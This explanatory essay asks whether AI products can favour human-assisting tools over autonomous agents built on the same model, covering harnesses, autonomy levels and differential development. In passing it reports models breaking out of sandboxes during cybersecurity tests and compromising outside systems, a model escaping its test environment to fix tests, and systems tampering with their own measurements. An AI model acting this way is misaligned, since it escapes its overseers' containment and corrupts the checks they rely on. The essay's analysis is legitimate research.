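# Can AI products favour human assistance over autonomous agents when both run on the same model?

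## How assistants and agents come to share one model

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reach the public in two broad kinds of product. With an assistant, such as a chat window that explains a clause in a contract, a person sets the pace, sees the intermediate results and makes the decisions. With an agent, the model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input between steps. For example, an agent told to book a flight might work through travel sites until it has a ticket.

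Some people who study the risks of AI would like assistants to get ahead of agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly, for instance by breaking into a website. But the two kinds of product usually run on the same models. The index documented thirty prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all of them used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also run ordinary chatbots. A better model therefore improves both agents and assistants, and some conclude that product design cannot favour either. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which parts of an AI system the two products share.

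### From training to product

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other material. Then, in pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to reduce its errors. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet specialised for any task, including assisting people or acting autonomously.

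Post-training makes the model's behaviour more definite. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and the training rewards those they prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a check for correctness, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training, and from using more computing power when the model answers, rather than from larger pretraining runs alone.

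The third method matters most for agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) credit it with much of agents' current skill in building multi-step plans and using software tools. It works best in programming, where automated tests reveal errors quickly, whereas checking an answer in law takes a qualified practitioner. The developer has therefore already given the model a good deal of practice at acting before a product builder rents it, which is one reason some would rather shape the model than the products built on it.

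From here on, "base model" means the trained model that several products share, after all the developer's training and before anyone builds a product on it. Bengio and colleagues, like many engineers, reserve the term for the raw result of pretraining, but the dispute over products is about the later model. Its general capability is the broad ability that improves its scores on many unrelated tasks at once.

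The company that trains a model, called the provider, usually sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send text to the model over the internet and get its output back. Some developers instead publish a model's parameters for anyone to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight. A product combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, connects GPT-5 and other models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

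Everything that a builder decides without changing the model makes up the product layer, and the largest part of it is the harness, the software that feeds the model its context, gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) offers a formula: agent equals model plus harness. A model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. The harness runs it in a loop, which Reid and colleagues break into three steps. The model produces a plan for making progress, the harness carries out an action, and the result goes back to the model as fresh input for another round. (When they write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output would count as planning if a person had produced it. They make no claim about what goes on inside.)

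The effect of the harness is easy to underrate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects cases in which researchers kept the same model and changed the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 completed one of fifty programming tasks (2%) in one coding harness and six (12%) in another. This sixfold gap is weak evidence by itself, because it rests on so few completed tasks and nobody equalised the computing power that the two runs used. A better-controlled comparison tested a single package of harness changes on 169 tasks, and complete solutions rose from 43 to 72.

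Permissions and sandboxing also belong to the harness. Permissions determine which actions run automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. The sandbox is a hard boundary around the files, networks and processes the system can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat the two separately because they can fail separately. A program can stay inside its sandbox and still delete everything in the folder it had access to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised outside systems. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments OpenAI ran afterwards, in which the models' measured tendency to attack systems beyond the task fell more than a hundredfold in some conditions when they ran with the harness and instructions of a released product instead of the research set-up. The figure is the company's own and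 covers one evaluation.

The last layer is the interface: what the person sees, and what she can do about it.

These layers are not fully separate. Gertler and colleagues note that developers post-train models together with particular harnesses. A model may therefore work better in its developer's own agent than in another company's assistant, even though both call it through the same API.

### Two literature tools on one model

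Suppose a medical researcher wants to know whether vitamin D supplements prevent chest infections. She could use either of two tools that call the same model through the same API.

The first is a literature-review assistant. The user types a search, the program fetches papers, and the model extracts what each paper claims. Every claim appears beside the sentence that supports it. She accepts some, rejects others, chooses the next search and writes the review herself.

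The second is a research agent. She types the question once. The model outputs a search query, the harness runs the search and returns the results to the model, the model then outputs the name of a paper to open, and so on until the report is finished.

Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight parts and illustrate them with a browser-based research agent much like the second tool. The following comparison adapts their entries for the agent and fills in the same rows for the assistant.

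| Part of the system | Literature-review assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same |
| Route to the model | Provider's API | Provider's API |
| Planning and stopping | Researcher picks each search and decides when she has enough | Model output sets each step; the run ends with a report or at a limit |
| Context and memory | The question, the papers on screen, the claims she has accepted | The question, all retrieved pages, running notes |
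| Tools | Search, text extraction | Search, text extraction, page navigation, note and report writing |
| Standing instructions | Give each claim with its supporting sentence; draw no overall conclusion | Prefer primary sources, flag conflicts, write a full report |
| Sandbox | Chosen databases | Listed websites and one project folder |
| Permissions | Nothing enters the review until she accepts it | Searching, reading and writing run without asking |
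| Checking | Researcher, claim by claim | Harness compares the report with the pages it cites |
| Runtime | A short burst of calls for each request | A long chain of calls, with saved progress and retries |
| Interface | Claims beside sources, with accept and reject buttons | A progress log and a finished report |

Only the first two rows match exactly, but the tools are nearly the same. The differences in planning and permissions make one product an assistant and the other an agent. A programmer could turn the assistant into a crude agent in an afternoon by accepting every claim automatically and letting the model's output choose the next search. Commercial harnesses already have settings of this kind. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, describes products in which users, projects and whole organisations set different policies for the same agent without changing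 the model.

Turning an agent into an assistant takes more work than the reverse. Pausing the agent after every step would satisfy the definition of an assistant, but the researcher would have to read raw search results and half-formed notes. The screen that puts each claim next to its sentence has to be designed separately, and the agent doesn't need it.

Those who call capability fungible, meaning usable for either purpose without loss, base their argument on the top row. When the provider releases a model that reads clinical trials more accurately, both builders can switch to it by changing the model's name in their code, and both tools improve the same day.

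### Autonomy comes in degrees

Most real products fall somewhere between these two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. Its example keeps the model, tools, computer and request constant, with the user asking for help understanding what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT appeared.

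1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes lines of code in her analysis.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent leads and asks for her opinion, for example on which part of the literature deserves a closer look. She can comment, pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take the controls.
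4. Approver. The agent turns to her only when it meets an obstacle such as a login page, or needs a signature on a consequential step.
5. Observer. She can read the log, and she has an emergency off-switch.

The literature-review assistant is at level 1 and the research agent is at level 5. If the agent's builder requires it to ask before signing in to a publisher's site, it drops to level 4.

Feng and colleagues argue from this that autonomy is a design decision, separable from capability. A builder can require a very capable system to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Their case rests on worked scenarios, not experiments, and it is stronger for lowering autonomy than for raising it, because raising it on a hard task fails if the model is not capable enough. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy.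 It also affects the test they propose, which assigns a level according to the least human involvement a system needs to reach a set success rate. With a better model, the same harness could receive a higher level.

Other scales tie autonomy to capability from the start. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, contrasts the Feng scale with two others. One, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars, grades what the system can do. In the other, by Morris and colleagues, higher autonomy comes with greater capability. The choice of scale therefore biases the answer about products a little. The Feng scale suits a comparison of two tools on the same model because it can rate them differently.

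Staufer and colleagues applied the scale to products on the market. They rated ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same product at anywhere from level 3 to level 5. Comet, Perplexity's browser, operates at levels 4 and 5, and users cannot easily steer it after submitting a query. Business platforms for building automated workflows tend to sit at levels 1 and 2 while an employee designs the workflow, and at levels 3 to 5 once it is running. The Index includes only products that can reach level 2 or higher and excludes tools for a single field, so it does not count pure assistants and has little information on specialised literature tools.

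### Differential development

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set out the idea of differential technological development in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He advised speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that raise it, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later restated the idea in *Differential technology development* as a consideration for governments, research funders and companies. In the abstract, they start with the preferential support that low-emission technologies have received, and note that some technologies reduce the risks of others while some are safer substitutes for them. Policy can affect when these technologies arrive relative to the riskier ones.

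A literature-review assistant would count mainly as a substitute for the agent, because the researcher might otherwise hand it the same job. The assistant has to be good enough, soon enough, for her to prefer it.

Forethought, a research organisation, has worked out a version specific to AI. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) the field splits along two lines. One separates applications, the particular uses to which people put AI, from paradigms, the underlying ways of building it. The other separates speeding up from slowing down. That makes four parts:

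- Speeding up applications: building better forecasting tools, say, before the market gets round to it.
- Slowing down applications: discouraging investors or developers from a risky use.
- Speeding up paradigms: favouring agents that run a language model inside a readable harness over agents trained end to end, because outsiders can follow their steps more easily.
- Slowing down paradigms: taxing or regulating a less transparent approach.

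In a podcast conversation about the main essay, Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote it with Owen Cotton-Barratt, places her own work in the first part. The question of assistants and agents also belongs mainly there, since a builder who improves a literature-review assistant is trying to speed up an application. It touches the second part when a company withholds features that an agent would need. Proposals to shape the model itself belong on the paradigm side.

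Forethought prefers speeding up useful tools because one team can build them without anyone's consent, whereas a team that abandons a risky tool may find that a competitor has taken its place. However, in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) expect the possible head start to be sometimes only weeks or months for commercially obvious applications, and longer for uses that the market neglects. They also make an exception, relevant to both assistants and agents, for learning algorithms and in most cases model architectures, which they consider too general to favour one application over another.

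Forethought's preferred applications are not all assistants. One is software that negotiates on behalf of governments or companies. Vaintrob describes such a system trying out many proposals with its counterparts before it brings its human principal a deal to approve, which is roughly level 4 on the Feng scale. Forethought sorts applications by their purpose, while the distinction between assistants and agents depends on who makes the decisions along the way, so a tool can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

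## The argument that shared capability cannot be steered by products

Anyone who hopes to put assistants ahead of agents by building better assistants assumes that product work can move the two apart. The case against this has no single author. It joins claims by people who disagree about a good deal else, and in its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Assistants and agents run on the same base models.
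2. Gains in those models are general, so they reach every product built on them.
3. Anyone with access to a model can build an agent on it.
4. Agents make at least as much use of each gain as people with assistants do.
5. Therefore work on products cannot change the balance between assistants and agents.

Hardly anyone disputes that the products share models. The claim that capability gains are general draws on what Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* recounts how researchers kept building human expertise into their programs, and methods that relied on more computing power kept overtaking them. In chess, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that encoded what strong players knew. By the same logic, a company that spends a year training a legal assistant to read contracts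 may find that next year's general model reads them better without that training.

The claim about access goes back to an older debate over "tool AI". *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern Branwen, quotes the debate's main text, in which Holden Karnofsky compared two programs that both work out which action would score best on some measure. The tool displays that action, as Google Maps displays a route, while the agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought this was good for safety, because programmers can stop at the display. However, if the two programs differ only in their last step, another programmer can turn the tool into an agent by adding that step. Companies already build agents on models they didn't train. GitHub, for example, runs its Copilot agent on its own harness with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

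### Why agents might make better use of each gain

Gwern's essay mainly defends the fourth claim. Most of its examples predate chatbots, and the tools it discusses are software that only computes answers and leaves every action to people.

Its economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As one step of a process gets faster, the remaining steps take up more of the total time, so speeding up that step further saves less. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. The overseer therefore slows the process by a larger factor as the software gets faster. Suppose a model drafts a report in an hour and a person takes another hour to check it. Removing the check halves the time. If the next model drafts the report in six minutes, removing the check cuts the time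 from 66 minutes to 6, an elevenfold speed-up. This calculation doesn't include the value of the check, which may be large.

Gwern uses advanced chess, in which people play with computer help, as an example of human checking that stopped being useful. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters left most of the play to the program and picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, in Gwern's account, people increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, and their main contribution now is to prepare openings. But chess favours the agent because the rules are fixed, the result is unambiguous, and a program can play millions of practice games. None of these conditions holds when the medical researcher in the vitamin D example decides whether to include a trial.

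Gwern also argues that the freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. A program that chooses which data to study, or how long to work on a problem, learns more from the same resources. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself. This is good evidence about training but weaker evidence about products, because the developer finishes training before anyone builds on the model, and an assistant benefits from that training as much as an agent does.

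The essay also contains what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because an agent whose only action is to communicate is a tool. Gwern adds that the agent must have had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But the proof compares the agent with the software alone, not with a person using it. She can also act, and she can accept every suggestion, so by the same reasoning she can match the agent except for the time she takes and the errors she adds. The proof also covers only a given moment, so it gives no reason to think that the agent's lead grows as models improve.

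Gwern accepts that law, fear of rare disasters or worry about many systems failing at once could slow or stop adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them would remain. The essay cites a dissenting view from Eric Drexler (2019), who argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) put the economic case more bluntly in *The future of AI is already written*. They describe agents that automate jobs and tools that assist people as a "false choice". They write that AI will help workers in the short run because its abilities are limited, but that full substitutes will be far more competitive in the long run. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, unattended. They support this by arguing that technologies have historically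 arrived in roughly a fixed order. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for instance, discovered the same process for smelting aluminium on opposite sides of the Atlantic in 1886.

The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the forecast. So does their critic Luke Drago, whose company, Workshop Labs, is working on AI aligned to individual users. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers that people have changed the order in which technologies arrive. His main example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. He hopes that tools for workers will become cheaper with scale in the same way, but concedes that they may not stay competitive on every task.

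Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can do without a technology, such as nuclear power, when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. The dispute is therefore largely over whether a person with a good assistant is a close enough substitute for an agent. General history can't settle that question, and the answer probably differs between cleaning rooms and reviewing clinical trials.

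### No effect, a fading effect, or an effect that favours agents

People who say that products can't steer a shared capability may mean that product work doesn't change the balance between assistance and autonomous agents, that it shifts the balance only until better models or competitors catch up, or that work on assistants ends up helping agents more. These claims need different evidence. The first is the least defended, and none of the writers above holds it without qualification. Even Barnett and colleagues think that assistance comes first and that people can delay what follows.

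The claim that the effect fades comes from people who favour product work. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024), 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, encouraged founders to build AI tools for better judgement, but warned them to find an approach that the next generation of models would improve instead of making obsolete. Forethought describes two risks. The first is that market forces may swamp the work. Others may have already taken the best opportunities, or may invest less in an application once somebody else is funding it, and automation may make the same work very cheap to repeat later. The second is that the work may become irrelevant because the underlying technology changes, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived.

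Research on harnesses gives some support to the worry about better models. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) distinguishes parts of a harness that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from parts that let it attempt harder work. As models improve, the first kind becomes unnecessary and the second more ambitious. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared elaborate harnesses with a lightweight one on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, using the same model in each comparison. Weaker models scored roughly 10 to 14 percentage points higher with the elaborate harnesses, and the advantage generally shrank as models got stronger.

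Part of that shrinkage may come from the test, since two harnesses that both solve most of the tasks have little room to differ. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) ran five harnesses on small models and found that the effect of the harness could appear to rise or fall with model size, depending on the measure used. By contrast, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) found that when models rewrote their own harnesses, the stronger model of each family gained more. One of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 9 points lower with its new harness, mainly because that harness deleted information the model still needed.

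These studies all tested harnesses for agents. If agent harnesses and assistant features lose value equally fast as models improve, agents gain no advantage. They would gain one only if assistant features lost value faster, which the studies didn't test.

Forethought's researchers think the work can be worthwhile even if its benefits fade. They suggest choosing applications that the market neglects, and preferring good datasets to scaffolding made for one model, because datasets stay useful for longer. Vaintrob argues that a boost that lasts only until the next generation of models could still matter if it comes at a critical time. She cites research by Epoch AI, which found that improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, could be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in pretraining compute. Fine-tuning changes the model, so not all of that gain belongs to the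 product layer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a small boost could reverse the order in which a protective capability and a dangerous one arrive. A later Forethought article, *AI for AI for Epistemics*, makes the same point about order to argue for investing before the tools become trivially cheap. These arguments support only a temporary lead, and they depend on somebody knowing roughly when the critical time will be.

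One version of the claim that agents come out ahead is called the "planning overhang". The term is modelled on "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to use it. The idea arose when leading language models could plan and forecast fairly well but did not pursue goals. People had expected the first goal-seeking agents to plan poorly, which would give society time to deal with them while they were weak. If good planning tools already exist, the first agents can use them and skip the weak period. Someone who accepts this argument might even prefer to speed up agents and slow down the planning tools.

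Agents arguably gain more from the same model improvement than people who use the model for help. Suppose a person's planning skill is 100 and a model improves from 90 to 110. If she always uses the better of her own plan and the model's, she goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%. An agent that depends on the model goes from 90 to 110, a gain of 22%. But this difference exists only while models are overtaking people. When the model goes from 110 to 121, both gain 10%, provided she can still recognise the better plan.

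The planning overhang has turned out to be a poor forecast. Developers trained models to act as well as to answer, and agents improved step by step with the models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different reason to expect agents to benefit. It argues that systems trained to be more effective tend to behave more like agents, whether or not their makers want them to. If so, a better model might also make the assistant act somewhat more like an agent. The examples, which include a model that broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, clearly show unwanted initiative, but they don't show that a builder can't contain it with permissions and a sandbox.

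### The argument as arithmetic

A small model helps to show which premises do the work. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Let c be general capability, set at 1 for today's models. Let h be the quality of the product layer in assistants and a the quality of the product layer in agents. Then suppose:

Assistant's output = h·c^α

Agent's output = a·c^β

The exponents α and β say how strongly each output responds to a better model. With an exponent of 1, doubling c doubles the output. With an exponent of 1.5, doubling c multiplies it by about 2.8. Dividing the first line by the second gives the balance between the two:

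Assistant's output ÷ agent's output = (h/a)·c^(α−β)

Suppose that capability is strictly fungible, so that a gain in the model helps both products in the same proportion. Then α equals β, the exponent α−β is zero, and c drops out. If h and a both start at 1 and a builder doubles h, assistants are ahead by a factor of 2, and they stay ahead by that factor even when models are a hundred times more capable. Only product quality can then shift the balance. Strict fungibility therefore supports the claim that general model improvements won't favour assistants, but not the usual conclusion that products can't steer shared capability.

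Concluding that there is "no effect" also requires product work to be fungible, which it would be if every improvement to the assistant could go straight into an agent. For example, if a builder doubles h by writing a better program for finding clinical trials and agent builders copy it, a also doubles and the ratio returns to 1.

If agents respond more strongly to c, with α at 1 and β at 1.5, the ratio becomes (h/a)·c^(−0.5). Doubling h again puts assistants ahead by a factor of 2 at first, but the lead is gone once c has quadrupled, because c^(−0.5) is then one half. More generally, the lead from doubling h lasts until c reaches 2^(1/(β−α)), which depends heavily on the difference between β and α.

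| How far β exceeds α | Growth in c that cancels a doubling of h |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.25 | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 4-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold |

So showing that agents gain more isn't enough. If they gain only slightly more, a good assistant could keep its lead through many generations of models. Even in the row with a gap of 0.5, the work on h helped, because without it the ratio would have fallen to one half by the time c quadrupled, instead of returning to 1.

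Forethought worries about a different kind of fading, in which the assistant's advantage shrinks even if agents gain no more than assistants do from better models. This happens when product work adds a fixed amount to what the model can do instead of multiplying it. Suppose the assistant's output is c + 1 and the agent's is c, where c is 1 at today's capability. The assistant is twice as good today, but only 25% better when c reaches 4 and 10% better when c reaches 10. A list of instructions that makes up for a model's poor reading of tables behaves like the added 1. A screen that lets a researcher check each claim against its source may behave more like a multiplier, since a better model gives her better claims to check. 80,000 Hours in effect advises looking for multipliers.

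The mathematical model treats capability as one number, although a new AI model can improve a lot at writing code and hardly at all at explaining it. It also measures only the balance between assistants and agents. If α and β are both 1 and c grows tenfold, the ratio stays the same, but agents do ten times as much, including any harm they cause. Assistants would reduce that harm only if people used them instead of agents or to defend against agents.

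### Three questions for the evidence

A change in c can shift the ratio in favour of agents, and a change in h or a can shift it in favour of assistants, which leaves three questions to answer.

Amdahl's law and the chess example suggest that β exceeds α where a person's checking adds little but delay. It might not where the person's judgement still limits the work, because a better model then makes each hour of their time more valuable. A useful test of whether β exceeds α, and by how much, would be to improve the model and compare the gain for assisted people with the gain for an agent doing the same tasks. The answer also matters for work on assistants because, as Forethought notes, some applications could speed up AI progress generally, and a faster rise in c harms the balance if β is larger than α. Forethought expects this effect to be very small for something like negotiation software,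 and possibly larger for tools that automate research.

Some improvements to an assistant, such as better search or cleaner data, are immediately useful to an agent too. Others, probably including a screen that shows claims beside their sources, help only because a person is there. But an interface can also record what experts accept and reject, and a developer could use those records to train an agent. Whether a feature favours assistants may therefore depend on who keeps the records.

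**Who can limit *a*.** A builder can leave autonomous features out of a product, but that lowers *a* only for that product. Someone else can write a wrapper, a thin program that calls the same model in a loop. The model's provider has more control because it decides what outsiders can do through its API, but it loses most of that control once it releases the model as open-weight.

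## The argument that products decide what a model's capability is used for

People who look to products for a solution start with how a model's output is used. The same paragraph can be harmless in one place and part of a crime in another, and nothing in the model determines which.

### The same email in two places

The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in March 2024 in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology). Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, language models wrote persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person from public information. But such an email might say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient needs to open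 a file. The harm is in the file, which the model never receives. To rule out phishing at the model level, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most questions that someone growing a dangerous virus would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They also cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had about fifty times the effect of false ones, so a model that wrote only true sentences could still help a disinformation campaign. They conclude that most defences belong where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse, because hosts can learn more from an account's history than from a single request.

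They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and so, in their view, is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They first also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think it is reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, because that harms legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

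Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements for either side don't help. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning and testing models is not useless, and O'Keefe accepts many of their points.

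Their essay is mainly about misuse, and it leaves out much of what separates assistants from agents. They say their argument applies less strongly to accidents, which are a large part of the worry about agents. They also set aside people's overreliance on bad legal or medical advice, a large part of the worry about assistants. They think studying the model makes sense for that problem.

The argument from missing context also weakens as the model does more of the job. A chatbot that writes one email sees little evidence of fraud. An agent that runs the whole fraud looks up the victim, writes the email and builds the fake login page, so its input contains most of the evidence, unless the criminal splits the work among several agents. To make a case for assistants, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that defences outside the model hinder unattended programs more than they hinder people.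 Some probably do. A bank that asks for a fingerprint before each payment stops an agent running alone but delays a person by only a second. An email scanner, however, treats messages from agents and people in the same way.

### Supervising the steps

Ought, a non-profit research lab, tried to influence what AI capability is used for by building Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts what they report, much like the literature-review assistant in the vitamin D example. Ought wanted advances in AI to help more with research, long-term forecasting and planning than with persuasion, military robotics or keeping people looking at a screen.

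The technical idea behind Elicit appears in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), which contrasts two ways of building a machine-learning system. In an outcome-based system, the developer scores the final result and adjusts all the parts together to raise the score. DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi this way. One part of MuZero looks like a model of the world, but training rewarded only how well the parts worked together, so nobody can assume that this part means anything by itself.

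In a process-based system, the developer breaks the job into steps that people understand and checks each step. Ought's example is someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. She clarifies the question, lists candidate papers and checks whether each one studied people like her, was a randomised trial and has a low enough risk of bias. She drops the papers that fail and summarises the rest. Software can divide the work more finely. To find out whether a study was double-blind, it might have the model check whether one paragraph mentions a placebo, and show the user the phrase the answer is based on.

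Ought gives two reasons for preferring this approach. First, many important tasks have no outcomes to learn from. Developers cannot wait thirty years to score a thirty-year forecast, but they can measure within minutes whether a clip in a video app kept someone watching. If they can train only on outcomes, AI will become good at holding attention long before it becomes good at policy. Second, a system trained to maximise a score may eventually find ways to raise the score without doing the job, for example by tampering with the measurement.

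The market adds to the first problem. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from a letter to investors, says that organisations like to buy things with clear, measurable payoffs, which makes help with hard-to-check decisions difficult to sell. Elicit started with health economics, where drug companies estimate how cost-effective a treatment is. These estimates are hard to check, but a lot of money depends on them, and about 30% of the twenty largest drug companies had signed agreements with Elicit by April 2026. The letter concedes that much of this work is persuading authorities that a drug is worth paying for, and persuasion was one of the uses that Ought had hoped not to favour.

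When Ought took questions from the public in August 2022, one questioner objected that "high-quality reasoning" is about as general as a skill can be, and that somebody could use it to plan military robots or a persuasion campaign. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought and now runs Elicit, answered that every tool has some use outside its purpose, but is unlikely to work as well as tools made for that use. He agreed that misuse was a concern but thought it fairly tractable, because Ought could monitor and restrict what people did with Elicit.

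This is a reasonable answer for the website but a weaker one for the methods, because Ought also published a library and a tutorial for building systems out of small steps, and anyone can use them for other purposes.

A related worry was that Elicit would speed up AI development. Ought replied that a tool useful enough to do that would be just as useful to people working on safety. But if both groups gain in the same proportion, the balance between them doesn't change. The more promising part of the reply was a plan to focus on safety researchers, which is a decision about whom a product serves.

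None of this is yet an argument for assistants over autonomous agents. The questioner who raised military robots also asked whether Elicit was safe because it only gave advice, and the answer was that for very advanced AI there isn't much distinction between advising and acting. The long-run case depended on people being able to follow and check the steps, whoever carried them out.

Elicit's later history fits that answer, because a team that set out to steer capability with an assistant now sells an agent as well. Ought spun Elicit off as a company, which raised $9 million in venture funding. In December 2025 Elicit (2025) launched research agents that ask a few clarifying questions and then search, evaluate and write while the user watches. It released a more capable Research Agent in August 2026, and at the end of September it added a feature that reruns research on a schedule and reports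 back for review. Users can still trace each claim to a sentence in a source, and the older search and review tools remain.

The method may have made that step easier. The company describes its strategy as making hard-to-verify tasks easy to verify, so that models can do more of them. A check that helps a researcher trust a claim can also let a harness accept the claim without her review.

Elicit makes its most direct argument for assistants in *Planning is unsolved*, published in May 2026. As developers train models on longer tasks, the models have to become better at planning to finish them. But a model that can plan its way through a set of failing software tests may still be little help to a manager choosing between two designs for a drug trial. Elicit proposes software that simulates many ways the trial could go, with slow enrolment, patients dropping out or a rival's results arriving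 early, and then looks for plans that would still work. *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* makes the point more broadly, calling agents "only a very narrow slice" of what designers could make.

So far the claim about planning is the intuition of a company that sells such tools. To support it, Elicit would have to compare decisions made by people using its software with decisions made by an agent on the same model. Its published test, *BioDecisionBench*, instead consists of 40 tasks drawn from 26 cases of faulty reasoning in the life sciences. According to Elicit, its Research Agent covered 76.7% of the key considerations, against 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. These scores measure the advice, not what a person decides after reading it. Elicit also doesn't name the model inside its agent, so readers can't tell how much of the eight-point gap comes from the product layer.

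### When a short lead is enough

Forethought's case for speeding up chosen applications holds even if the lead they gain is temporary. Suppose a model able to help amateurs design a dangerous virus will arrive in June, and software to screen DNA orders for such designs will arrive in August. A team that speeds up the software by three months has it running in May. The software would have been running by autumn anyway, but the team's work removes the two months in which someone could have placed an unscreened order.

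Such delays matter more when progress is fast. If general capability doubles every six months, an application that lags three months behind the best model has about 30% less capability than it could. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a temporary boost can compound, for example when a better tool speeds up data collection for its successor.

They suggest several ways to gain time. A team can collect material a future model will need, such as records of past mistakes for a tool that helps people avoid bad decisions, or the working notes that scientists usually throw away. It can write a benchmark, which gives developers a target and sometimes a training signal. As AI takes over more research, the team can also persuade the people who allocate computing power to spend some of it on protective uses.

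Other delays have little to do with AI. An application may need a better interface, a trusted brand or an institution ready to use it. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Stuhlmüller suggests that help with adoption might matter most, because little time may remain before AI automates research.

Much of this would speed up agents too. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to automate research on AI safety, and a fully automated researcher is an agent. Their argument favours assistants only if people will still be making the important decisions during the critical period and would decide differently with better help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt believe this of at least some decisions, since they expect good assistants to prevent catastrophic mistakes by helping people make sense of fast-moving events. A commenter on Ought's plans was less hopeful,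 noting that people can foresee pandemics reasonably well but few important actors care enough to prepare. If decision-makers understand a problem but don't care enough to act, a better assistant won't help much, even if it arrives early.

### Who moves the slider

In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, gave software builders a practical version of the product argument. He recommended that they give each product an "autonomy slider", which lets users choose how much to hand over to the AI for each task. One of his examples was Cursor, a program for writing code. Its user can accept a suggested line, ask for a change to a selected passage or a whole file, or let an agent work on the entire project.

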